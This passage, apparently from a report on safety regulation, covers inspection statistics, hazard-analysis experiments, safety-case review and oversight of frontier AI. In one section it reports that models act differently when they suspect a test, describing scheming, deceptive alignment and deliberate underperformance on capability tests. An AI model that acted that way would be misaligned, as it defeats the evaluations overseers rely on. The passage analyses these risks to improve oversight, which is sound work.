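Other figures favour the European regimes. Weaver, in a law journal article, cites data showing that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. But the countries also differ in their installations, companies and workforces, and their death rates include falls and lifting accidents as well as explosions. *Regulatory approaches* found no difference between the regimes, but its data were incomplete and countries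 did not report incidents consistently, so the regimes may still differ in safety.

### Why common injuries are a weak guide to rare disasters

Researchers could detect a 9 per cent fall in workplace injuries because injuries are common. Let N be the number expected in an uninspected group, so that a similar group with inspections expects 0.91N. If injuries occur independently, the gap between the two groups is larger than the usual 95 per cent margin for chance when

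0.09N > 1.96 × √(N + 0.91N), or N > about 900.

At 27 serious injuries per workplace, 34 workplaces in each group would have the required number of injuries in five years. Real studies need more workplaces because injuries cluster at some sites.

The same test is impractical for disasters because they are so rare. If two countries each had 1,000 oil platforms, and each platform had a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster in any year, each country would expect one disaster every ten years and would take 9,000 years to reach 900. Even if one country's regime halved the risk, the formula would require about 23 disasters in the other country, which would take 230 years.

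Regulators therefore look for something more common to measure. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) includes injury rates among the available indicators of risk in American offshore work. But Wilkinson, citing Hopkins, warns that the rate of injuries that keep people off work does not track the risk of fires and explosions. The causes are different, so a site can prevent falls with better boots and handrails and still risk an explosion because its relief valves don't work.

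An agency that judges itself by injuries can make a disaster more likely. For example, a refinery might have 20 injuries a year and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. If the regulator moved its inspectors from relief valves to walkways, injuries might fall to 18 a year while the chance of an explosion doubled to 2 in 1,000. There would still be about a 99 per cent chance (0.998⁵) of no explosion over the next five years, in which case the statistics would show only the fall in injuries.

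The methods that worked in these studies are also harder to apply to rare accidents. Johnson and colleagues could predict injuries because thousands of workplaces had already reported them. There have been too few meltdowns to train a similar model, so a nuclear regulator has to rank dangers by analysing designs, and a mistake in that analysis may go uncorrected for decades.

The lesson about auditors is easier to apply to other settings than the 9 per cent figure, because an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it whether the harm is common or rare. If the harm is rare, a false report may also go undiscovered for longer.

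Counting events that could have led to a disaster, such as leaks or failures of a safety system during a test, is a better substitute for counting disasters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with its accident precursors. But this helps only if companies recognise and investigate such events. In the refinery programme, OSHA issued 68 citations over incident investigations, some to companies that had not investigated events such as leaking pump seals and releases of flammable vapour.

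## What experiments and surveys show about hazard analysis and safety-case review

Hazard-focused oversight relies on analysts to find the dangers that matter and on reviewers to notice bad arguments about those dangers. Researchers can study both tasks by giving people the same design to analyse, or the same safety case to review, and comparing what they find.

### What analysts find with each method

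Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided 21 students in Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. For each method, the group had two hours of training, then two hours to write safety requirements for the system's software.

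| Method | Average share of all the requirements reported | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did significantly better than the other two methods, and the extra time it took does not fully explain the difference. Groups using STPA took 23 per cent longer than groups using FMEA but produced 36 per cent more requirements.

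The first column reports what Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, which normally means the share of the right answers that someone found. They had no list of right answers, so they divided each group's count of requirements by the number that all the groups reported. The three averages add up to exactly 1, which would happen if the total counted a requirement twice when two groups found it, or if no two groups found the same one. Either way, the score shows which method produced the longest list, and a long list may still omit the most dangerous problem.

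The participants also had little experience of safety analysis, and the comparison is based on only nine group reports, three for each method. The task probably suited STPA better than fault trees, since STPA ends by producing requirements.

In another experiment, *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 participants from industry and academia used ordinary fault trees and a newer version built up from a system's components. The newer method made no significant difference to the number of correct solutions, though a trial this small could easily miss a modest improvement.

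Leveson says that STPA has beaten the older methods in every comparison. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that STPA's developers, or people who had worked with them, carried out the earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA. In one of those comparisons, on an air traffic procedure, the analysts identified 19 safety requirements missing from the official analysis.

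Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher used STPA, and another later used FMEA without reviewing the first one's results. They spent about the same time and found similar numbers of hazards, 22 with STPA and 21 with FMEA. Matching the two lists leaves 30 separate hazards:

| Found by | Hazards |
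|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

Each method missed serious dangers. FMEA missed 11 hazards, seven of which the STPA analyst had rated as catastrophic. Only FMEA identified that the car might fail to switch from automatic to manual braking, a failure that tied for the highest risk score in the FMEA.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. On this count FMEA found 19 hazards, and STPA found 11 of those 19. If STPA found the same share of all the hazards, the total would be

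22 × 19 / 11 = 38,

so both analysts would have missed about eight. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that a hazard one analyst overlooks is no harder than average for the other to find. Neither analyst identified any hazard that came from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but the driver is supposed to respond to its warning.

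The FMEA also shows how a severe hazard can rank low. The analyst multiplied scores from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. An attack that imitated one of the car's sensors scored the maximum 5 for severity but only 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection. The result was 15 out of a possible 125, so a regulator who worked down the list from the top would reach this hazard late.

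This comparison cannot separate the effects of the methods from those of the two people who used them. The Stuttgart experiment has a similar weakness, since only one group applied each method to each system. To learn how much analysts agree, researchers would have to give several teams the same method and system. Until they do, a regulator should be cautious about treating one team's hazard list as complete, whichever method it used.

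### Whether reviewers spot a bad argument

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues searched three real safety cases for faulty reasoning. The cases concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, the management of all of Europe's airspace as a single system, and a store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation. Two of the researchers read each case separately and then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies.

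| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by either | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Single European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Swiss waste store | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 45 | 8 |

The two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. Part of the disagreement arose because the vertical spacing case repeated one bad inference about 15 times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But if that inference is counted only once, 31 fallacies remain, of which both reviewers found five or six, so the rate of agreement hardly changes.

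The most common fault in the vertical spacing case was evidence that did not support the claim above it. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of the four supporting statements said only that someone had specified various parts of the training. An auditor checking only for completeness would have missed this fault because all four statements were present.

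Both reviewers did notice a more dangerous gap in the airspace case. Its argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, which left out what might happen when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement between reviewers, and two reviewers are too few to measure it well. Because the reviewers expected to find fallacies, they may have been quicker to see them. They judged only the reasoning, since they were not experts in air traffic control or radioactive waste. Two of the three safety cases were also preliminary, and a system with a badly argued safety case may still be safe. But if two people trained to look for the same faults mostly find different ones, a regulator that assigns one reviewer to a case should expect that reviewer to miss many faults.

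### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to make reviews more consistent by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. The reviewer scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a figure for the main claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results still made sense. They found at least one implausible result for nine of the 12 techniques.

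In one example, a system had 21 hazards and good evidence that engineers had dealt with each. The technique scored the argument 0.80 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, and the score fell only to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08.

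Because the formula gave all 21 hazards equal weight, strong evidence about 20 of them hid the lack of evidence about the other, a mistake that hazard-focused oversight is meant to prevent.

Another technique included a figure for the reviewer's confidence that the engineers had identified all the hazards.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
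|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

A reviewer who had almost no faith in the hazard list would therefore still be 86 per cent confident in the system.

A third technique can give a hazard log a high score for having the right paperwork, even if the people who produced it were incompetent. To judge whether the log is trustworthy, the reviewer answers questions such as whether the person who checked it was independent of its author, whether attendance records exist for the hazard workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers who were known to be hopelessly incompetent but worked independently and had attended every workshop. The reviewer could truthfully answer yes to each question, because records showing that the engineers were incompetent still count as information on their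 competence, and the log would receive a very high score.

Graydon and Holloway chose these cases to make the techniques fail, so the cases do not show how often an ordinary calculation would mislead. But the inventors had offered little evidence that the techniques were reliable. Most had only worked through an example that gave a plausible answer. One group presented its technique to 21 safety experts, who had not seen it tested, and then surveyed them. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral.

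Cyra and Górski, who invented another of the techniques, asked 31 master's students to rate steps in an argument on a five-point scale, and later to rate some of the same steps again. A student's two ratings of the same step typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the kind of argument. The technique's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much, but Cyra and Górski had used the same students' answers to set its parameters. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a person's judgement of an argument can shift noticeably with nothing new to read than that the technique is accurate.

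### Raising doubts systematically

A reviewer can also list the reasons each claim might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. Suppose the claim is that the fuel software closes the valve when the tail tank holds 4,000 kg, and the evidence is a set of passed tests. One defeater is that the gauges read low in a steep climb, which would make the claim false. Another is that the tests used an earlier version of the software, so they would not support the claim even if it were true. The engineers must then answer each defeater with new evidence or change the design.

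Raising the first of these doubts requires knowledge of fuel gauges, while a careful auditor could raise the second from the records alone. Reviewers can therefore raise doubts in either documentation-based or hazard-focused oversight, depending on which claims they start with.

Lists of past mistakes may help a reviewer who can't think of any doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters. Greenwell and colleagues listed 33 fallacies in eight groups and planned trials to see whether students and engineers would review arguments more accurately with the list than without it.

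Software could take over some of the work. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) proposed this in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* because manual review requires expensive expertise. A language model could also easily suggest defeaters, but somebody would still have to judge them. If a model suggested 200 doubts about a safety case, ten of them serious, and a reviewer needed 15 minutes to assess each one, sorting them would take 50 hours. That is half the time available to the reviewer in the earlier example, and the reviewer might still dismiss some of the serious ones.

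A good test would therefore give two groups of reviewers the same number of hours, one with the model's suggestions and one without, and count the serious flaws each group found. It is easier to check whether the model can reproduce doubts that experts have already written down, but that doesn't measure whether it can find the doubts they missed, which the regulator needs most. A long list of answered doubts could also make everyone overconfident if it omitted the important one.

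### What practitioners report

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng and colleagues (2018) invited 45 people to an interview about safety cases. Nine agreed, including two assessors from an American federal agency. Seven of the nine said that the clear structure of a safety case helped developers and assessors communicate. One analyst said that writing down the argument made him notice assumptions and ask whether he had evidence for them. Supporters of safety cases claim this benefit more often than any other.

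The participants also rated the benefits and difficulties from 1 to 5. Communication and clearer thinking about safety averaged 3.86 each, and usefulness for new systems that no regulation yet covers averaged 3.71. These averages are possible with seven replies but not with nine, so the gap probably amounts to one person scoring one point lower.

The practitioners considered size the greatest difficulty, because large safety cases are hard to navigate and understand, followed by keeping the safety case up to date as the software changes. Some also worried that a manufacturer could overlook or leave out a hazard, but this ranked sixth of the seven difficulties. This may be because people who work with safety cases every day worry most about what slows them down, and an omitted hazard causes them no trouble until someone discovers it.

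Interviews like these can show how people use safety cases, but the participants could not know whether their systems would have been less safe without one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that the evidence as a whole has the same limitation. They found very little research on whether the money and effort spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere. The main review of the subject relied on published work and interviews. The three researchers describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Their criticism carries extra weight because they work at the University of York, where much of the modern safety-case method was developed.

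They also explain that better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager is likely to pay for the same project twice so that researchers can compare two forms of assurance. A study that tested only whether safety cases have any effect would be of little use, because they have an effect just by taking money from other safety work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want researchers to set out rival explanations of how a safety case changes what engineers do, including unflattering ones, and test them against each other.

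They acknowledge that most other safety activities have not been shown to work either. The lack of evidence is therefore no reason to prefer a documentation audit to a safety case.

### The missing comparison between reviewers

None of the studies described here compared reviewers told to check that a safety case is complete with reviewers told to start from the worst hazards. Such a comparison would help regulators decide how to instruct their staff, and it would cost far less than comparing whole regimes. Researchers could plant known flaws in a realistic safety case, randomly assign professional reviewers to one instruction or the other, and give everyone the same number of hours.

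The number of reviewers needed is manageable. Suppose that a reviewer checking for completeness has a 30 per cent chance of catching a given serious flaw, and one who starts from the worst hazards has a 50 per cent chance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

opportunities to catch a flaw. If the safety case contained five serious flaws, 18 reviewers in each group would provide them. The real number would be somewhat higher, because a reviewer who catches one flaw is more likely to catch another.

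The researchers would have to deliberately include missing tests and outdated records as well as false assumptions about the system, since a case with only one kind of flaw would favour the reviewers told to look for it. They would also need independent experts to rate the severity of each flaw before the trial. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a reviewer who found 20 small mistakes had done better than one who found only the mistake that could bring down the aircraft.

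## Whether hazard methods work on learned systems

The analysts and reviewers in those experiments mostly worked on systems whose engineers had written down what each part should do, but a learned system gets most of its behaviour from training on data. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, engineers collect thousands of street images in which people have marked every pedestrian. A training program then adjusts millions of numbers in a neural network until the network's outputs closely match the marks, without any engineer writing a rule for recognising a person.

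Hazard methods work far better on bounded learned systems, which do one stated job in a stated setting, than on general-purpose models. A pedestrian detector is bounded, and so is a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. General-purpose models, such as large language models, accept almost any request, and their developers cannot list the uses in advance.

### What each step needs

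| What hazard analysis needs | Runway or pedestrian detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| A stated function | Available | Only a broad purpose |
| A list of failure modes | Available for the whole network, but not for its parts | Incomplete |
| Failure rates | Measurable for conditions like those in the tests | Misleading when people search for failures |
| Independence between parts | Doubtful if the parts learned from similar data | Doubtful for the same reason |
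| Requirements traceable to the design | Available down to the edge of the network | Mostly missing |
| Stability after approval | The network can stay fixed, but its surroundings change | The model, its tools and its uses all change |

A functional hazard assessment starts from what the system is for. A runway detector, for example, can miss a runway, report one that isn't there, put it in the wrong place, or report it too late. Engineers can rate the severity of each failure in the usual way. A chatbot developer can't do this for "answer questions", because that function covers everything from a child's homework to a chemist's synthesis. An accurate answer can also do harm, since the same explanation of a toxin could help a doctor or a poisoner. Analysts can start from the losses they want to prevent, as STPA does, but they still have to think of the ways a model could contribute to each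 one.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) requires parts whose failures have predictable effects. A fuel gauge that reads low has a predictable effect, but a single number inside a neural network has no separate function. Engineers can instead treat the whole network as one component and list the ways its output can be wrong, though they can't use the analysis to identify which inputs will cause those errors.

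It is possible to measure how often a detector errs on test images, but hard to know whether that rate will hold on the street. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA as calling this the main challenge of machine learning: guaranteeing that training on a sample of data will produce adequate performance on data the system has not seen.

For a general-purpose model, an average failure rate can be badly misleading because some users look for failures on purpose. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help in only one of every 10,000 attempts to trick it. If the attempts are independent, someone who automates 30,000 of them will succeed at least once with probability

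1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

A pump that fails once in 10,000 uses doesn't face an opponent who can repeat the test until it fails.

Independence is also hard to establish. Two networks trained on the same images may both fail to detect an unusual pedestrian, and a language model that checks another model's answers may share that model's weaknesses.

Traceability is the biggest problem for a documentation audit of a learned system. In the fuel system, an auditor could trace "never tail-heavy" to a routine in the code. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE state in their slides on machine learning in aircraft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that nobody can directly trace a network's low-level design to functional needs, because a machine developed it. Werner's *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise argues that standards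 such as DO-178 fall short because the basis of development has shifted from requirements to data.

Some of the audit's tests also reveal little about a learned system. Level C software needs tests that run every statement in the code. In a simple network, processing one image can run nearly every statement, because the network does the same arithmetic on every image. An auditor could record full coverage after a single test and know almost nothing about how the detector behaves.

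### A pedestrian detector worked through

A hypothetical driverless shuttle bus carries passengers around a town centre. It runs only in daylight, at up to 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), and never in fog or snow. A neural network locates pedestrians in camera images and sends their positions to the braking system. All the figures are invented.

The worst hazard is that the shuttle keeps moving towards a pedestrian whom the network has missed, located wrongly or detected too late. Another is that it brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there, which could throw a standing passenger to the floor. A third is that the shuttle keeps driving when fog comes down during a trip and takes it outside its operating conditions.

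Engineers can turn the worst hazard into a requirement. If the shuttle slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs

8.3² / (2 × 5) ≈ 6.9 metres

to stop. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, which adds 2.5 metres. The network must therefore find any pedestrian in the shuttle's path before the distance falls to 9.4 metres. This is a derived safety requirement, meaning a specific requirement that engineers work out from a hazard or a general safety obligation. DO-178C uses "derived" differently, for requirements that designers add themselves.

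Suppose the camera can first see a pedestrian at 20 metres and takes ten images a second. The network gets about 12 images before the shuttle must brake. If it misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in all 12 is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion. But the misses are not independent, because 12 images of one person are nearly the same picture. If the network never recognises one pedestrian in 1,000, perhaps because a large parcel hides most of the person's body, the true chance is at least 10⁻³. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk by a factor of at least a billion, which is the same mistake as treating two fuel gauges with a shared cause of failure as independent.

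The University of York's AMLAS method, which researchers there published in 2021 for machine learning in autonomous systems, gives engineers a route from the requirement to a safety argument. They turn the system's safety requirement into requirements for the network, then assemble evidence about the data, the training, the testing and the installation in the vehicle. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, also from York, recommends keeping three kinds of argument apart: why the hazards are under control, why anyone should trust the evidence, and what the operator must do in service. For the shuttle, some of the claims might look like this:

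| Argument | Claim | Evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard control | A warning at 9.4 metres lets the shuttle stop in time | Braking tests on wet and dry roads | Stopping on oil or with badly worn tyres |
| Hazard control | The network finds pedestrians by that distance | 30,000 recorded encounters without a miss | Performance on people unlike those in the recordings |
| Trust in the evidence | The recordings represent the town's streets | Counts of who uses the streets, and when | Kinds of pedestrian that nobody thought to count |
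| Trust in the evidence | People marked the test images correctly | A second team marks a sample again | Pedestrians whom both teams overlooked |
| Operation | The shuttle stops if fog comes down | Trials with artificial fog | Gradual changes that the fog sensor cannot detect |
| Operation | The operator will notice a decline | Weekly review of late detections and hard stops | Misses that leave no record because the person jumped clear |

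By the 3/r rule, 30,000 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below one in 10,000. A fleet that meets a million pedestrians in its path each year could still miss 100 of them. The rate is also an average across all pedestrians. If only 30 of those recorded used wheelchairs, the test supports only a miss rate below about one in ten for wheelchair users.

A documentation auditor might accept the test because the plan called for 30,000 encounters and the records contain 30,000. A hazard-focused reviewer would ask which people the network is most likely to miss, and could have the team record 3,000 wheelchair users. If the network missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate for that group would fall to about one in 1,000. That would be a large improvement for a tenth of the original recording effort, but it depends on the reviewer identifying wheelchair users as a group the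 network might miss.

The hazard analysis may do more good by making the shuttle's safety depend less on the network. Engineers could add a laser scanner that stops the shuttle for any solid object. If the scanner missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and its misses were independent of the network's, both would miss the same person about once in ten million encounters, or once in ten years for the fleet. But heavy rain could weaken both sensors at once, so the engineers would need to test them together in rain before claiming that figure.

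The evidence can also go out of date without any change to the network, for example when electric scooters become common or a new road layout changes where people cross. If engineers retrain the network to recognise scooters, the training may change how it responds to everybody else. Engineers can use traceability links to decide which tests to repeat after changing written software, but they have little basis for leaving out any test after retraining a network.

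### How aviation and road guidance handle this

Aviation regulators have kept the hazard assessment and added evidence about data and training. EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements may not describe a learned system's behaviour as fully as they do a conventional system's. It wants evidence, clearly linked to the aircraft's safety assessment, that the system works safely within a declared operational domain. That evidence includes how the company selected and labelled its data and whether the data represent real operations. EASA also wants companies to watch for declining performance after approval, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

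EASA suggests that authorities ask what the system should *not* be used for. The shuttle's engineers could say in one sentence that it should not run at night, in fog, in snow, or above 30 km/h. The developer of a general-purpose model can forbid particular uses, but it cannot describe all the conditions in which the model has been shown to work.

These expectations are not yet binding rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU's AI Act leaves civil aviation and motor vehicles largely to their own sectoral laws. EASA published its first proposal for aviation in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also extended its draft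 technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation that may operate with no human present.

The SAE and EUROCAE standard would put the network inside a "machine learning constituent", a package with a defined boundary. Ordinary safety methods apply outside the boundary, and new objectives for data and learning apply inside it. FMEA likewise works down to the level of the network but not inside it. Under the 2025 draft, a company must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and the standard cannot be used if the component needs an assurance level stricter than C. The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and stay fixed afterwards.

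If the runway detector were the only guide for an automatic landing in fog, a runway reported in the wrong place could destroy the aircraft, so the draft would not allow that use. If the detector only gave the crew a cross-check on another landing aid, engineers might rate its failure as major, and the draft would apply. SAE International and EUROCAE present the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit is cautious, but it depends on the severity rating being right, and Boeing's rating of MCAS as major proved too low.

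The first SAE ballot on the draft standard drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a study of how reinforcement learning would fit. Because the standard has not been published, no aircraft system can have a service record under it. EASA has meanwhile worked on individual projects under special conditions. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager said a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026.

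Road-vehicle engineers had to deal earlier with hazards that arise when nothing has failed, because a camera system can work as designed and still classify a pedestrian as a shadow. Under ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for such hazards, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown hazardous ones. For the shuttle, a person behind a large parcel is an unknown scenario until someone records it. Engineers can only estimate how many scenarios they have not yet found.

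UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics that the case must address or justify leaving out. It also expects companies to monitor whether the case's assumptions still hold once the vehicles are in service, using indicators they track. It sets no limit on how often a detector may miss a person. An assessor could use the lists to check that the case is complete or to look for the worst hazards, so the standard does not determine which kind of oversight a learned system will get.

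### What frontier AI safety cases lack

Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare these proposals with established practice. They work at the University of York and so have a stake in that practice, though Habli had earlier criticised the evidence for it.

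Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of frontier safety cases. A conventional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. The frontier proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, and mostly argue that testers could not find a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development rather than because they pass tests without crashing. They want the argument to cover choices such as which data to remove before training.

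AI development can fairly be compared to aircraft design, but a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence about a learned model than about an aircraft. An engineer who thickens a fan blade can calculate how much stronger it will be, but a developer who removes some documents about pathogens from the training data cannot calculate how much this will reduce the model's knowledge of pathogens, since the model may reconstruct the missing information from other sources. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing the trained model.

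Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of derived safety requirements among the most significant gaps. In established industries, engineers can work out specific requirements for their own system from the obligations in regulations and standards. The shuttle's engineers used its speed and brakes to turn "do not hit pedestrians" into a requirement of 9.4 metres. There is no accepted way to turn "do not help anyone build a biological weapon" into a requirement for a language model. Requiring the model to refuse 99.99 per cent of dangerous requests would still permit the failure rate that let a persistent attacker succeed in the earlier example.

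Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case for two dangers. A model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each danger, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. To reduce the weapons risk, for example, a developer might train the model to refuse to help, add guardrails because that training is imperfect, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

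The sketch shows where evidence should go but not how much would be enough, which derived requirements would specify. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. They point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity in an ordinary risk assessment appears infinite. They propose the British test of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, but a developer would still need some estimate of the risk to know whether another safeguard was worth its cost.

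Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases, because it is so hard to secure a model and rule out deception. He would rather they reported the evidence on risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects that evidence throughout development. Like Leveson, Greenblatt objects mainly to documents that argue for a conclusion, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

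### Whether capability thresholds already focus on hazards

Frontier developers could answer that they already use a hazard-focused method. They pick a few severe harms, such as a biological attack, and define the capability level at which a model could make each harm much more likely. They test each model for these capabilities and promise stronger safeguards if it crosses a threshold. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel with safety integrity levels, the grades that several industries use to set how much a safety function must reduce a risk.

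The reply is a good one, because testing for capability partly avoids the need to list uses. If a model lacks the ability to find new flaws in a bank's software, no user can get it to find one, however they word the request. A safety case based on inability can therefore be fairly short. But once a model crosses the capability threshold, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will stop everyone who tries to get past them, which brings back the problem of unlisted uses.

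The method is also weaker at finding hazards than at testing for the ones already chosen. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but describe no systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius's trial found that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss. Thresholds also leave out harms below the chosen severity. One influential proposal counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when it reaches that scale.

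Capability thresholds also differ from integrity levels in who sets them. An industry standard sets integrity levels and defines the work each one requires, whereas AI companies set their own thresholds and safeguards. Some safety engineers have long criticised even integrity levels. Capability thresholds are therefore best seen as a partial hazard method, good at directing effort towards a few recognised dangers. A regulator that relied on them would still need someone to look for dangers that no company has listed.

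### Models that recognise a test

Any test of a model's behaviour assumes that the model will behave the same way in use. Engineers can usually take this for granted with a machine such as a jet engine, which cannot detect that it is being tested. But software can be written to detect tests. Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars, exposed by regulators in 2015, recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. Programmers had written that rule on purpose, so a reviewer with the code could have found it. A language model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and a reviewer could not find this by reading the code.

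There is some evidence that models already behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Feakins and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent by training models to reason about rules against deception. The OpenAI and Apollo researchers reported that the models' written reasoning often contained references to a possible test, and that this awareness made covert behaviour less common. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

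Adding more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem. Suppose that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a model with the tendency has an 80 per cent chance of recognising every test in a set and behaving well. Even if the tests would otherwise always catch it, a clean result leaves the chance at

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17 per cent.

Running ten times as many tests would leave the figure at 17 per cent, because all the tests share one cause of failure. The same problem can weaken capability tests, since a model that recognised one might deliberately do badly.

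These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The objection means that a clean result deserves less weight unless developers can show that the model could not tell the test from ordinary use. The tests are still useful, because a failure reveals a problem. Developers can also look for evidence that depends less on the model's cooperation, much as the shuttle's engineers added a scanner that did not need to recognise a pedestrian. A model with no access to a power station's controls cannot operate them, whether or not it recognises a test, as long as the barrier holds.

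## What regulators and outside reviewers of frontier AI check in practice

Most laws on frontier AI start from a document that the developer writes about its own safety work. Depending on the law, an overseer may check whether the company published the document, whether it did what it promised there, or whether the model is dangerous regardless of those promises. Only the last check can reveal a hazard that the company left out of the document. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, with laws or bills in at least five American states.

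### State laws built on the developer's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), each company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework.

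Anyone can check whether the framework is on the company's website, but it is harder to check whether the company complies with it, because most of the evidence is inside the company. The company has to explain in the framework how it decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. It chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. If it commits in the framework to running a set of hacking tests before every release and then skips them, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Skipping the tests is not a breach if the framework never included them. A company with a vague framework therefore takes less legal risk than one with a demanding framework.

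Under SB 53, the state also receives some information about the dangers themselves. Developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and they must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the developers write these reports too, and the law gives no state agency the power to test a model.

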